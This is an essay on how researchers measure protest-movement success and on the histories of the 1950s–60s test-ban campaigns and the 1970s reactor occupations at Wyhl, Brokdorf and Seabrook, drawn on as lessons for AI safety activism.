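# What anti-nuclear and climate youth movements can teach AI safety activism

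## How researchers judge whether a protest movement worked

AI safety activism is public campaigning for limits on the most advanced artificial intelligence. Since 2023 its supporters have protested for a pause, a freeze or a ban on such systems. Some openly copy the Nuclear Freeze, the American campaign of the early 1980s to stop both superpowers from adding to their nuclear arsenals, and the climate school strikes that began in 2018. They cite these movements as proof that protest works, but social scientists have argued for half a century about what would count as proof.

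The political scientist Sidney Tarrow defines social movements as "sustained challenges to powerholders in the name of a disadvantaged population". The word "sustained" excludes a single march or riot. "Disadvantaged" is an awkward description of the people nuclear and climate campaigns speak for, who are everybody or people not yet born, but the rest of the definition fits.

Students are common in these movements because they have free time and live and study close together, so one recruit can reach dozens of others within a week. Few of them have a career, a mortgage or children that an arrest would put at risk, a condition sociologists call biographical availability. The drawback is turnover, because experienced organisers graduate every few years.

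### What counts as success

The American sociologist William Gamson made the first systematic attempt to measure success, in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). He traced what became of a representative set of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945, many of them trade unions. Gamson counted two kinds of success (Giugni 1998, *Was It Worth the Effort?*). A group won acceptance if its opponents came to treat it as a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests. It won new advantages if the people it spoke for gained something during its campaign or afterwards.

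Gamson called it co-optation when a group gained recognition but no benefits, and preemption when the authorities granted benefits without recognizing the group. He called it a "full response" when a group got both and collapse when it got neither. Campaigners most easily mistake co-optation for victory, because a ministry or a company can invite them to every consultation and change nothing.

Groups did better when they had a single demand, reserved some benefits for people who took part, and had a central leadership, a formal bureaucracy and no factional splits. Groups that used disruption or violence succeeded more often, while groups that suffered violence succeeded less often. Political crises seemed to affect the results, but whether the times were generally quiet or turbulent mattered little.

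These findings are correlations among 53 cases, and critics challenged them. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) lists the main criticisms: Gamson compared only two variables at a time, so he could not separate one cause from another, and one group's success may have depended on another's. Gamson published his full data, so others could reanalyse them. Several reanalyses with better statistics broadly supported him. One found that groups did best when they did not seek to displace their opponents, and that having more allies helped. But the sociologist Jack Goldstone reanalysed the same data and found that organisation and tactics had no effect. In his account, when groups won depended on national crises. If he is right, a campaign's success depends much less on its skill than on whether it happens to be active when a crisis comes.

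Later scholars added a third outcome, getting an issue onto the agenda. A legislature cannot vote on a problem that nobody has raised, so a movement may have its main effect years before any law passes. The political scientist Paul Schumaker made this the second of five steps: officials hear the group, they take up its issue, they pass a policy, they enforce it, and the original grievance eases. A campaign can get through two of these steps and stall. Hanspeter Kriesi, also a political scientist, separated winning new advantages from preventing new disadvantages. This distinction is important for campaigns against weapons, reactors or AI systems, because they succeed when something does not happen, which is hard to observe and even harder to credit to anyone.

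### The counterfactual problem

A movement caused a change if the change would have happened later, or not at all, without it. Nobody can observe the *counterfactual*, the world without the movement.

Giugni uses the fall of the East German regime to show how hard it is to tell what a protest caused. In January 1989 a march in Leipzig drew 150 to 200 people. By that autumn the Monday marches there drew between 110,000 and 450,000, and Communist rule fell. But Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in Moscow had already weakened the regime, and without them the marches might never have grown so large. Some doubt remains even in a much simpler case. In 1995 Shell dropped its plan to dump the Brent Spar oil installation at sea within weeks of a Greenpeace boycott, but a politician may have privately pressured the company. Parties, the press, interest groups and public opinion all influence the same decisions,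 which is why Kolb, in *Protest and Opportunities*, attributes much of the difficulty in this field to "causal complexity".

Activists' estimates of their own impact can depend heavily on a guess about what would have happened without the protests. Ozden (2021), in *A case for nonviolent protest*, estimated that Extinction Rebellion, a British climate group he had worked for, avoided 16 tonnes of greenhouse gas per pound spent. That would make it about twelve times as cost-effective as a leading climate charity. But his range for the comparison ran from 0.4 to 32 times, so the charity may have been more cost-effective, and the result depends on how much of Britain's climate policy he credits to the protesters. He acknowledged both his bias and his uncertainty.

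Researchers have four main ways to estimate what would have happened without a protest movement. Historians search archives for evidence that leaders were thinking about protesters when they made a decision. This works well where minutes and diaries survive, though officials seldom write down that they were afraid of protesters.

Other researchers compare countries, as Herbert Kitschelt did with the antinuclear movements of four Western democracies. The figures activists quote most often come from larger comparisons. Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth found that nonviolent campaigns around the world succeeded about 53 per cent of the time and violent ones about 26 per cent. Research in the same tradition led to the claim that a campaign almost always wins once 3.5 per cent of the population takes an active part. Ozden notes that this research mostly covers attempts to change the regime in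 authoritarian countries. The 3.5 per cent figure is therefore of little use for judging campaigns that ask an elected government to regulate an industry.

Survey experiments create a counterfactual by describing a protest to some randomly chosen people, describing a different one or none to the others, and comparing the answers. Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave did this with elected politicians in Belgium and found that larger protests with a more united message influenced them more. Other researchers have since used the method to test radical tactics such as road blockades. The weakness is that respondents know they are in a study, and reading about an invented march is quite different from seeing a real one outside their office.

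A natural experiment compares real protests that chance, usually the weather, made larger in some places than in others.

### Rain on Tax Day

The Tea Party was a conservative American movement for lower taxes and smaller government. It held its first big national protest on 15 April 2009, the day tax returns are due, when between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended more than 500 local rallies. Republicans won the November 2010 midterm elections in a landslide. Comparing counties with large and small rallies would not show that the rallies helped the Republicans, because conservative counties produce both more protesters and more Republican votes.

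Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, got round this by comparing 588 counties where at least a tenth of an inch of rain fell that day with 2,170 where less fell. They adjusted for how likely April rain was in each county, so that they were not simply comparing wet regions with dry ones. After that adjustment, whether a county got rain that day was close to random. The two groups had also voted much alike in 2006 and 2008.

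On average, 0.16 per cent of the population attended the rallies, and rain lowered that figure by 0.082 percentage points, or about half. A year and a half later, the share of the population voting Republican was 1.04 points higher in counties where the rallies had dry weather than in those where it rained. Dividing 1.04 by 0.082 gives between twelve and thirteen extra Republican votes for each extra protester. Votes for Democrats hardly changed, so the rallies seem to have brought out new Republican voters more than they converted anyone.

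Representatives from districts where it did not rain on the rallies also voted more conservatively, by roughly one additional vote in 2010 out of the 24 that the American Conservative Union, a lobby group, used to score them. The most useful result for organisers may be that places with good weather for the 2009 rallies had more local Tea Party organisers the next year, and about twice the turnout at the 2010 rallies. The researchers conclude that a rally matters largely because people meet there and go on working together afterwards.

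The figure of twelve votes per marcher is valid only if rain affected votes through attendance alone. Madestam and colleagues concede that rain may also have made rallies less fun for those who came and newspapers less inclined to cover them. In that case the figure combines the effects of crowd size, mood and publicity. The comparison between counties also misses anything that reached all of them at once, such as national television. Madestam and colleagues estimate that Republicans gained 3.2 to 5.8 million votes nationwide, but say that the low end of their statistical range would be much smaller. The Tea Party also had a major party that welcomed its votes, so twelve votes per marcher is not a reasonable expectation for a cause that neither party has adopted.

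### Nonviolent and violent protest in the 1960s

Protest can also shift votes against the protesters' cause. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied how black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 affected presidential elections. The Democrats had by then become the party of civil rights, so he used their vote as a rough measure of white support for the protesters' cause. He compared counties that had a protest within 100 miles in the two years before the vote with similar counties that did not. Among counties that were at least 90 per cent white, nearby nonviolent protest raised the Democratic share by about 1.6 percentage points, while violent protest lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

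Wasow also used rainfall to test whether violent protest affected votes. After the assassination of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968, violence broke out at 137 protests, about 95 per cent of them within a week. Rain in that week made violence less likely, and from this he estimated that violent protest reduced the Democratic vote share in nearby white counties that November by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points. Rain earlier or later in the month, when there was little protest to stop, had no detectable effect on the vote, as one would expect if the violence was the cause. When Wasow simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the April violence, the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about three quarters of the runs.

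The direction of these results is more certain than their size. Ordinary comparisons of the same April events gave a loss of only 1.6 to 1.8 points, much smaller than the estimate based on rain. The simulation also assumes that every vote Humphrey lost went to Nixon, although some could have gone to George Wallace, a third candidate who ran on opposition to civil rights.

Wasow's explanation is newspaper coverage. Nonviolent marches, especially those that police or vigilantes attacked, led to front-page stories about rights, while violence by protesters led to front-page stories about riots. Public opinion followed the coverage. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5 per cent in December 1962 to 48 per cent in mid-1963, then fell almost as fast.

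Gamson found that unruly groups did better, and his results differ from Wasow's partly because the two men measured different things. A group can win concessions from an employer while losing the sympathy of voters. Gamson's cases also end in 1945, before television was common, and he suspected that violence worked only where the public did not much mind it. Schumaker's work similarly suggests that pressure tactics work better when a conflict stays between a group and its target than when the wider public joins in. Violence does not always repel voters, though, and a study of rioting in Los Angeles by Ryan Enos and two colleagues found a liberal shift in voting on some education ballot measures afterwards. Enos also warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying Wasow's results to today, because racial politics has changed and the destruction of the 1960s was on a different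 scale.

### What scholars of protest believe

In 2023 Social Change Lab, a research group that Ozden had founded, asked 120 academics what makes movements succeed. Apollo Academic Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023) gives the full results. The academics rated the strategic use of nonviolent disruption as the most important tactical factor, above media coverage and ambitious goals. Among organisational factors, they rated the ability to mobilise and grow quickly in response to outside events highest, and decentralised decision-making, which many activist groups prize, lowest. They thought infighting and a lack of clear political objectives were the most dangerous internal faults, so on this point they agree with Gamson.

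In Social Change Lab's *An expert survey on social movements and protest*, experts' support for disruptive tactics depended on how much public awareness and support an issue already had. For issues with high awareness and high support, such as climate change, 69 per cent thought disruption effective. This fell to 30 per cent for issues with high awareness but low support. For issues with little of either, 48 per cent thought disruption at least somewhat effective and 42 per cent at least somewhat ineffective. Forty-five per cent agreed that disruptive climate protests cause a backfire. The British public is more sceptical, with 78 per cent telling the pollster YouGov that disruptive protest hurts its own cause.

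Expert opinion is weaker evidence than a natural experiment, and the sample was not random. The organisers wrote to about 100 academics whose work they rated highly or who edited leading journals, heard back from just over half, and asked them to pass the questionnaire on. People who spend their careers studying protest may also be inclined to think it matters. Several respondents objected to generalising at all, including Pamela Oliver, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, who wrote that "context always matters".

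### Terms, and three questions

Some terms from this research recur in the history of nuclear, climate and AI campaigns.

- A *demand* is the specific thing a campaign asks a named decision-maker to do.
- A *frame* is the way a campaign describes a problem, so that people see who is to blame and what should be done.
- An *elite ally* is a person or body with institutional power, such as a legislator, scientist, union, church or company insider, who takes up the cause.
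- An *inside–outside strategy* pairs public protest with lobbying, lawsuits or election work by the same or allied groups.
- The *political opportunity structure* is the set of features that make a political system more or less open to outside pressure.
- A *trigger event* is a sudden event, such as an accident or an insider's warning, that makes a known risk feel urgent to many people.
- *Salience* is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, whichever side they take.
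- The *radical flank effect* is the change, up or down, in support for moderate groups that more radical groups in the same cause bring about.
- A *backfire* is a result that moves opinion, law or events away from the campaign's own aim.
- In AI campaigns a *pause* or *freeze* halts the development of more capable systems until certain conditions are met, while a *ban* forbids a class of systems outright.

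Gamson and his critics, Wasow and the surveyed scholars disagree about much, but they repeatedly emphasize factors that campaigners can at least partly control. Three questions therefore apply to every campaign from the 1950s marches against nuclear tests onwards. What did it demand, and from whom? Which allies with institutional power took up the demand, and what did they want in return? Which tactics did the campaign use, and how did the authorities and the public respond?

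## Students and the campaign against nuclear tests, 1957–1963

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested most of their nuclear weapons in the open air, and the wind carried radioactive dust, or fallout, to people far from the test sites. In March 1954 an American test in the Pacific irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. *The Power of Protest* (Wittner, 2004) reports that a petition against the bomb started by Japanese women collected 32 million signatures. In 1957 large protest movements with many student members grew up in Britain and the United States. The American movement called for an end to nuclear tests and got most of what it asked for. The British movement called for Britain to give up its nuclear weapons and won a vote at a party conference, but the party reversed the decision within a year.

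### SANE and the demand to end tests

In June 1957, 27 prominent Americans met in New York to discuss the dangers of fallout. By autumn they had become the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE. SANE introduced itself with a full-page newspaper advertisement that called on all countries to suspend nuclear tests immediately. Norman Cousins, the editor of *Saturday Review*, wrote it, and 48 well-known people signed it. According to the encyclopedia entry *National Committee For a Sane Nuclear Policy*, SANE had about 130 chapters and 25,000 supporters by the summer of 1958.

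Cousins wanted much more than a test ban. In 1945 he had argued that only a world government could save humanity from the atomic bomb. But the advertisement, quoted in the historian Lawrence Wittner's *Looking Back*, described a halt to tests as "a place to begin on the larger question of armaments control". This was sensible because only three governments then had nuclear weapons, and a test ban did not require any of them to give up existing weapons.

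The demand also addressed a harm that was already happening. Nuclear explosions produce strontium-90, which is radioactive, settles on pasture and passes through cows into milk. The body treats strontium much like calcium, so growing children store it in their bones and teeth. Nuclear war was hard to imagine and might never come, but families drank milk every day. On 15 January 1962, nearly 2,000 women and children picketed the White House in pouring rain, some with signs about strontium-90. They belonged to Women Strike for Peace, a loose network that wanted both superpowers to stop testing in the atmosphere. The group dominated press coverage of the anti-nuclear movement, and Boulton, writing on women's history, attributes this mainly to the way it framed its campaign around middle-class motherhood. A campaign about fallout had a weakness, because a government could end the fallout and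 still keep its bombs.

### CND and the Labour Party

British campaigners organised in response to their government's plan to test a hydrogen bomb at Christmas Island in 1957. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) held its first rally on 17 February 1958. The fullest account of its early years is *If at first you don't succeed* (Bulkeley, Goodwin and colleagues, 1981), a history in a socialist journal that is hard on CND's leaders. Before the rally, the leaders issued a cautious statement asking for a negotiated end to tests and a halt to new British weapons and missile bases. But the 5,000 people who came applauded loudest for speakers who condemned the bomb outright. Immediately afterwards, a meeting of supporting groups adopted unilateral disarmament, meaning that Britain should give up its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did. CND's supporters had replaced a demand that a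 British government might have met with one that neither main party accepted.

The Aldermaston marches were very successful at recruiting people. At Easter 1958 about 4,000 marchers set out on the 52-mile march from London to the weapons research establishment at Aldermaston, and 10,000 people attended the closing rally. Estimates of attendance range from 30,000 to 100,000 for the 1960 rally and reach 150,000 for 1961. By spring 1960 the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) had 500 adult groups, 160 youth groups and 100 college groups. Its leaders worried constantly about appearances, and in 1959 they banned political banners and told marchers not to wear anything distracting.

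CND sought influence through the Labour Party, then in opposition. Labour's annual conference voted on party policy, and trade unions held most of the votes, which each union cast as a block for its whole membership. In 1957 the conference had rejected unilateralism by 5,836,000 votes to 781,000. Activists then tried to win over the unions one by one. The most important one they won was the Transport and General Workers' Union under Frank Cousins (no relation to Norman), and in 1960 the shopworkers, railwaymen, miners and engineers followed. That October, at Scarborough, the conference rejected the official defence policy by 297,000 votes and passed two unilateralist motions, one by 403,000 and the other by 43,000.

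Labour's leader, Hugh Gaitskell, told the delegates before the vote that he would "fight, and fight, and fight again" to reverse the policy, and made clear he would ignore it in the meantime. Labour MPs re-elected him by 166 votes to 81. His supporters organised in the unions, and a compromise proposal to give up the British bomb but stay in NATO, the Western military alliance, gave wavering union leaders an excuse to retreat. Eleven unions with 1,551,000 votes switched back, and the 1961 conference approved Gaitskell's policy by three to one.

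The victory was weaker than it looked. Milan Rai, editor of the magazine *Peace News*, notes in an essay for ZNetwork that by CND's own account nearly all the union leaders on its side had "bowed reluctantly" to their members. When keeping the policy meant splitting the party, they had little reason to hold out. Even if Gaitskell had supported the policy, Labour could not have carried it out until it won an election. It won in 1964 on a manifesto that dismissed the American Polaris missile as a pretence of an independent deterrent, but the new prime minister, Harold Wilson, went ahead with buying it.

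### Collins against Russell

CND's chairman was John Collins, a canon of St Paul's Cathedral. He and several colleagues had come from a campaign against the death penalty that used publicity and lobbying between 1955 and 1957 to make a Conservative government restrict hanging. Collins wanted CND to work the same way, with a small committee of eminent people who would concentrate on changing Labour's policy. He thought breaking the law would put off the moderates whose votes he needed. By the summer of 1960 he had good evidence for this approach, since one union after another was siding with CND.

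Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and CND's president, thought legal protest had stopped getting attention. CND's own history quotes him saying that civil disobedience was "purely a practical question" and "a method of propaganda", necessary because the press was hostile. By February 1961 he was claiming more for it, writing in the *New Statesman* that if everyone who disapproved of government policy joined in mass disobedience, they could "render governmental folly impossible". A few hundred arrests are enough to get into the newspapers, but stopping a government from governing takes more people than the police and prisons can handle.

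Russell and others planned a Committee of 100, a group of prominent people who would publicly commit to organising civil disobedience. They hoped to launch it after a victory at Scarborough, but an invitation went astray and the *Evening Standard* printed it on the eve of the conference. Collins called the new committee "the greatest possible mistake", and Russell resigned as president.

Civil disobedience attracted publicity for most of a year. In April 1961 more than 2,000 people sat down in Whitehall and police arrested 862. Before the next big sit-down, that September, a court sent Russell, aged 89, to prison for a week and the authorities banned the demonstration. More than 12,000 people came to Trafalgar Square regardless, and police arrested 1,314 of them. CND's *Protesting on Holy Loch* attributes some of that turnout to the ban, because people came out to defend civil liberties.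 But civil disobedience also took some publicity away from CND. Up to 150,000 people attended the end of the 1961 Easter march, but the next day's coverage focused on a few hundred who left it for the American embassy and on the arrests that followed.

The mass sit-down failed to force the government to give way at the first serious attempt. For December 1961 the Committee of 100 called on 50,000 people to walk on to Wethersfield, an air base in Essex. The government fenced the perimeter and posted 5,000 air force personnel and 900 police. About 600 people sat down. Courts jailed six organisers, five of them for eighteen months. In September 1962 the Committee sought 7,000 pledges for another sit-down, got 3,900 and cancelled it. One leading member had complained at the end of 1961 that they had become "a public spectacle, a group isolated from the general body of public opinion".

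Bulkeley and colleagues explain the unions' switch, which led to Collins's defeat in the Labour Party, by Gaitskell's refusal to budge and the union leaders' dislike of a confrontation. Both would have existed without the Committee's sit-downs, so the sit-downs may not have caused the defeat, even though they began in February 1961 and the unions began to switch in March. Rai thinks that Collins and the Committee made the same mistake. Both treated the bomb as a policy that a government could drop, just as one had restricted hanging, when the bomb was close to the centre of British power. Wilson's purchase of Polaris fits that view. Peggy Duff, CND's organising secretary, blamed the members as well as the leaders, and wrote that they wanted "to remain respectable within the establishment and to challenge it too".

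### How SANE lost its students

The American movement had a similar quarrel about respectability, this one over communists. In 1960 Senator Thomas Dodd threatened to expose alleged communists inside SANE. The national board responded by excluding anyone with "totalitarian" sympathies, and that November it closed its New York groups and set up new ones. The Harvard Crimson's *Back Sane Against Eastland* reported that the rule also barred people who were not free to criticise other countries by the standards they applied to their own.

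Student SANE, the campus affiliate, refused to apply SANE's policy of excluding communists. The policy was badly timed for students, because in May 1960 police in San Francisco had turned fire hoses on students protesting against a congressional committee that hunted for communists. According to O'Brien's *A History of the New Left, 1960-1968* (1968), the affair discredited the committee on scores of campuses. Many students thought SANE was now doing the committee's work. After more than a year of argument, Student SANE voted in February 1962 to leave SANE and disband. Student Activism's *The Campus Antiwar Movement That Came Before Vietnam* (2013) reports that many of its members moved to the Student Peace Union.

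The exclusions may have made it easier for President Kennedy to use Cousins as an unofficial envoy to Moscow late in 1962, because senators might otherwise still have been calling his organisation a communist front. This is a guess. The harm is better documented, since SANE gave up a student wing just as campus interest in nuclear testing was growing fastest.

### The Student Peace Union and the 1962 march

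Pacifists and socialists at Midwestern colleges founded the Student Peace Union in 1959. It blamed the United States and the Soviet Union equally for the Cold War. The Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of August 1961, after a pause of nearly three years, and the United States soon followed with underground tests. Over the following academic year the Student Peace Union's membership tripled to more than 3,000. Its chapters protested against the tests and against fallout shelters, arguing that shelters made nuclear war look survivable and so more likely. In November 1961 fourteen students from Grinnell College in Iowa fasted for three days outside the White House to support the test ban treaty that Kennedy had proposed.

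The largest student protest came on 16 February 1962, when between 5,000 and 6,000 students from more than 100 colleges went to Washington. Tocsin, a Harvard and Radcliffe peace group, started the project. Its leaders included Todd Gitlin, later president of Students for a Democratic Society. The protest's demands went well beyond a test ban. The call to march, printed in The Harvard Crimson's *Students Plan Picketing to Protest Arms* (1961), included a demand for "new directions in foreign policy". Tocsin also wrote an eight-page policy paper to hand to members of Congress.

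Kennedy sent hot coffee out to the student marchers, which made the front pages. Congress received them less warmly. Representative Chet Holifield, a liberal Democrat, called their paper "a bunch of baloney". State Department officials gave the student leaders what one leader described as five naive lectures. Rubbin reported in *Marchers Coolly Received in Washington* that letters to Congress were heavily in favour of new tests. A legislative aide told him that the students might sway members if they could prove they spoke for an overwhelming majority. The leaders' White House meeting went better. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told them that the president was glad they had come because they helped to offset the vocal right wing. The United States still resumed atmospheric testing that spring.

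### How much protest had to do with the test ban

The claim that protest changed nuclear policy rests largely on Lawrence Wittner, who spent years in government archives researching his three-volume history of the disarmament movement. His evidence is strongest for the testing moratorium that the three nuclear powers began in 1958. In an article on OpEdNews (2023), he quotes President Eisenhower telling his weapons scientists that the country could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned him that the "slight military gains" of more tests would be "outweighed by the political losses". Officials made these remarks to each other while they were deciding, so they are better evidence than a memoir.

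But they show fear of public opinion, and organised protest was only one influence on opinion. The *Lucky Dragon* incident had alarmed the world before SANE existed. The Soviet Union also stopped testing first, unilaterally, which made Washington look like the obstacle. Students can claim very little credit for the 1958 halt in testing, because the Student Peace Union did not yet exist.

The moratorium the movement had won collapsed in 1961, and the British sit-downs and American marches of the next few months did not bring it back. Protest still had some effect on the Kennedy administration. Minutes of a National Security Council meeting in November 1961 record the president's doubt that the country could ever test in Nevada again "for domestic political reasons". His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later gave most of the credit for the 1963 test ban treaty to SANE and Women Strike for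 Peace, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, gave it to "world opinion".

The main rival explanation for the test ban is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the superpowers came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Diplomats had been discussing a ban since the early 1950s, and they agreed on one within ten months of the crisis. The timing also makes it harder to credit mass protest, because by late 1962 the British movement was past its peak and Harvard's activists were recovering from a crushing defeat. Hundreds of them had worked for H. Stuart Hughes, a professor who ran for the Senate on a peace platform, and the crisis sank his campaign two weeks before the vote. Wittner accepts that the crisis gave the talks new impetus.

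The movement did supply a go-between, Cousins, who met Kennedy in November 1962 and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in December. Khrushchev then sent Kennedy a long letter about a test ban. Early in 1963 the talks stalled over inspections. Khrushchev had persuaded his colleagues to accept two or three a year, believing that this would satisfy Washington, and felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more. In April Cousins spent six hours with Khrushchev and got him to accept that it had been an honest misunderstanding. He then urged Kennedy to give a dramatic peace speech and drafted some of the material for it. Kennedy gave the speech at American University on 10 June, and negotiators in Moscow reached agreement on 25 July. Arthur Schlesinger, a Kennedy aide, wrote that the State Department would never have proposed such a speech on its own. Cousins also ran the public campaign for ratification,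 and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 to 19.

The superpowers' own interests are clearest in the terms of the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space but allowed them underground. Underground tests were harder to detect from abroad, so allowing them removed the dispute over inspections. It also let the weapons laboratories keep testing. The National Security Archive (2003), a research group that publishes declassified documents, concludes that pressure for testing on both sides ended the moratorium and shaped the treaty. The ban on open-air tests also suited the powers that already had nuclear weapons, because it made it harder for other countries to develop them.

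Most plausibly, years of alarm about fallout made atmospheric tests politically damaging, the Cuban missile crisis made Kennedy and Khrushchev want an agreement quickly, and military interests determined what the agreement left out. Wittner goes further, comparing nuclear restraint without the disarmament movement to civil rights laws without the civil rights movement. He is also a campaigner, and his essays end by calling for more protest. His documents support the smaller claim that public pressure helped determine which tests stopped.

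### After the treaty

Testing moved underground and went on for decades. Most countries agreed to end it entirely only in 1996, with the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the United States signed but its Senate rejected in 1999. Cousins had hoped a test ban would be the start of disarmament, but most of the public considered the matter settled once it was signed. Peterson, in *Student Organizations and the Antiwar Movement in America, 1900-1960*, writes that the 1963 treaty left the peace movement without a central issue. *How to Save the World*, a 2025 review of four American anti-nuclear campaigns, finds the same pattern more widely, with governments moderating their policies partly in response to protest and so reducing the public's sense of urgency.

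The movement shrank for other reasons besides the test ban treaty. In 1963 the civil rights campaign in Birmingham, Alabama, gave students a more urgent cause, and by that autumn almost 1,000 at Harvard had signed up for civil rights work, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Political Activism in a Progressive Decade* (1963). Others were worn out, and many of those who remained soon turned to opposing the Vietnam War. The Student Peace Union merged into another group in 1967. In Britain, Russell left the Committee of 100 in January 1963, and Collins resigned from CND the next year, complaining about anarchists. Anti-nuclear crowds in both countries did not return to their earlier size until the early 1980s.

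## Reactor occupations in West Germany and New England

Between the test ban treaty and the early 1980s, the main protests against nuclear technology were about power stations. The 1973 oil crisis led Western governments to plan many more reactors. A reactor, unlike a missile policy, needs a building site, and a few hundred people can stop work by walking onto it. In 1975 farmers, winegrowers and students did this at Wyhl, a village on the Rhine in West Germany, and the utility never built its reactor. In 1977 about 2,000 people tried the same at Seabrook, on the New Hampshire coast. Police arrested 1,414 of them. One of the two planned reactors opened in 1990.

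### Wyhl

The state government of Baden-Württemberg first wanted a reactor at Breisach, a town near Wyhl. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of protest histories, 60,000 people signed a petition against it, and in 1972 the government gave up the site and picked Wyhl instead. Local campaigns against data centres also risk moving a project elsewhere without stopping it.

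Much of the argument at Wyhl was about wine. Scientists at the University of Freiburg worked out that the cooling towers would bring more fog and that the plant's water use would lower the water table. Opponents also objected to the procedure, because the state ran the public hearing and part-owned Badenwerk, the utility that wanted to build the plant. On the hearing's second day, in June 1974, objectors walked out carrying a coffin inscribed "The Death of Democracy?". The Protestant Church backed them, and a poll found 75 per cent of local people against the plant. But when residents voted early in 1975 on selling the land, 55 per cent were in favour. Opponents blamed letters that threatened residents with expropriation if they voted no.

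On 18 February 1975 about 300 local people, most of them middle-aged farmers and vintners, walked onto the reactor site at Wyhl and stopped every machine within an hour. According to Stephen Milder, writing for the Environment & Society Portal, they had practised. Activists from both sides of the Rhine had held a week-long trial occupation at a Swiss reactor site in 1973 and had occupied a lead works in Alsace in 1974. Police cleared Wyhl after a few days, but several thousand people retook it and stayed for most of the year. They ran a "popular university" with more than 60 courses and invited speakers from both sides.

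Accounts differ on who started the movement. Science for the People's 1978 article *ATOMKRAFT—NEIN DANKE* credits students and others from Freiburg with starting it and says the farmers joined as they realised what the reactor would do to their land. Milder puts the rural people at the centre. Either way, the students and scientists needed the farmers, because a conservative government could not easily dismiss conservative winegrowers as radicals.

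In March 1975 an administrative court in Freiburg withdrew the order that had allowed construction to continue while lawsuits were pending. It did not believe that a delay would cause an electricity shortage. Early in 1976 the state promised not to build until the courts had ruled, and the occupiers went home. A year later the court banned construction because of flaws in the design. Delay helped the opponents because the case for the reactor was weakening. Planners had assumed that demand for electricity would grow by 7 per cent a year, doubling every ten years, but after the oil crisis it grew much more slowly.

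### Brokdorf

People came to the Wyhl occupation from across western Europe and went home to copy it. Late in 1976 the authorities approved a reactor at Brokdorf, in northern Germany. They announced the permit only after the company had moved its equipment in overnight and police had blocked access. Two weeks later 10,000 demonstrators arrived, and large groups broke through the barriers and fought the police. Milder explains this by saying that the visitors had copied the occupation without the years of alliance-building before it, and that the police had also learned from Wyhl.

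The German movement survived the violence. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, a comparison of 18 countries before the 1986 Chernobyl accident, Kolb argues that the Brokdorf protests pushed nuclear power to the top of the national agenda. State branches of both governing parties, the Social Democrats and the liberal Free Democrats, began adopting anti-nuclear platforms. In 1977 courts suspended work at Brokdorf and three other sites. The Brokdorf judges asked how they could determine the public interest when politicians contradicted one another. The authorities issued no reactor construction licences between July 1977 and July 1982.

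The result was different in France. In July 1977 between 40,000 and 60,000 people marched on a reactor site at Malville, and the protest turned into a violent confrontation with police. The movement lost much of its credibility, and the government did not change its policy. Kolb attributes the difference to German parties splitting over nuclear power when the main French parties did not.

The German case is weak evidence that violence works when elites are divided, a conclusion that would qualify Wasow's finding that violent protest cost its side votes. Part of the German shift came before Brokdorf. The Freiburg court acted in 1975, and parliament tightened the safety standard for licences in August 1976. Unlike the French movement, the German one also kept its peaceful mass following after the fighting. Nor did the violence permanently stop the Brokdorf reactor, which eventually opened.

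### Seabrook

In July 1976 activists from New England formed the Clamshell Alliance to stop the Seabrook plant, with Wyhl as their model. Many of them thought lawsuits had failed to stop a single reactor. Police arrested 18 people at the first occupation that August and 180 at the second. Everyone who joined the third, in April 1977, had to attend a nonviolence training session of at least five hours. Each training group of 15 to 20 people then became an "affinity group", which made its decisions together and, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Civil Disobedience at Seabrook*, carried enough food, shelter and medical supplies for up to four days. Many of the occupiers were students. Arnie Alpert, then at Wesleyan University in Connecticut, organised two busloads. Local lobstermen, who feared that the plant's discharge would reduce their catch, brought some occupiers in by boat.

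Governor Meldrim Thomson called the weekend-long occupation "a front for terrorist activity" and had police from around New England arrest everyone who would not leave. Most refused bail, so the state had to hold hundreds of people in National Guard armouries for nearly two weeks, at its own expense, while reporters covered the story. Thomson then agreed to release them on terms favourable to them. Within a year, about three dozen similar groups had formed around the country.

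The Alliance made decisions by consensus, so no proposal passed while a member group still objected. Downey (1986), who attended the group's meetings as a researcher, reports in *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* that this worked remarkably well in the armouries. People there shared a goal and had all day to talk. By 1978 the Alliance had 13 regions, and major decisions went from local groups to regions to an Alliance-wide congress and back.

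That spring more than 5,000 people trained for a fourth occupation on 24 June. Then the state offered the site for a legal rally if the Alliance called the occupation off. According to *Beyond Seabrook* (Schneider, 1978), the governor made the offer on 12 June, which left twelve days for a decision process that needed months. Local landowners who had promised camping space were receiving threats. The coordinating committee accepted the offer without a full consensus, mainly to keep the neighbours' support.

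About 20,000 people came to the rally, ten times as many as had occupied the site in 1977, and many were local residents who would never have risked arrest. But the committee's decision split the Alliance. Members accused the committee of elitism and of subverting the process, and some hinted that it was working for the police. In 1979 those who wanted to cut through the fences left to form the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook. About 1,500 people joined its occupation attempt in May 1980, and the police and National Guard drove them off with clubs, fire hoses and mace. Downey dates the end of both groups to 1981, although protests revived later in the decade.

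This seems to support Gamson's view that centralised groups without factions do better. But the consensus rules also helped the Alliance recruit people and hold them together in jail. Its mistake was having no agreed way to decide quickly, since any competent opponent would eventually make an offer with a deadline.

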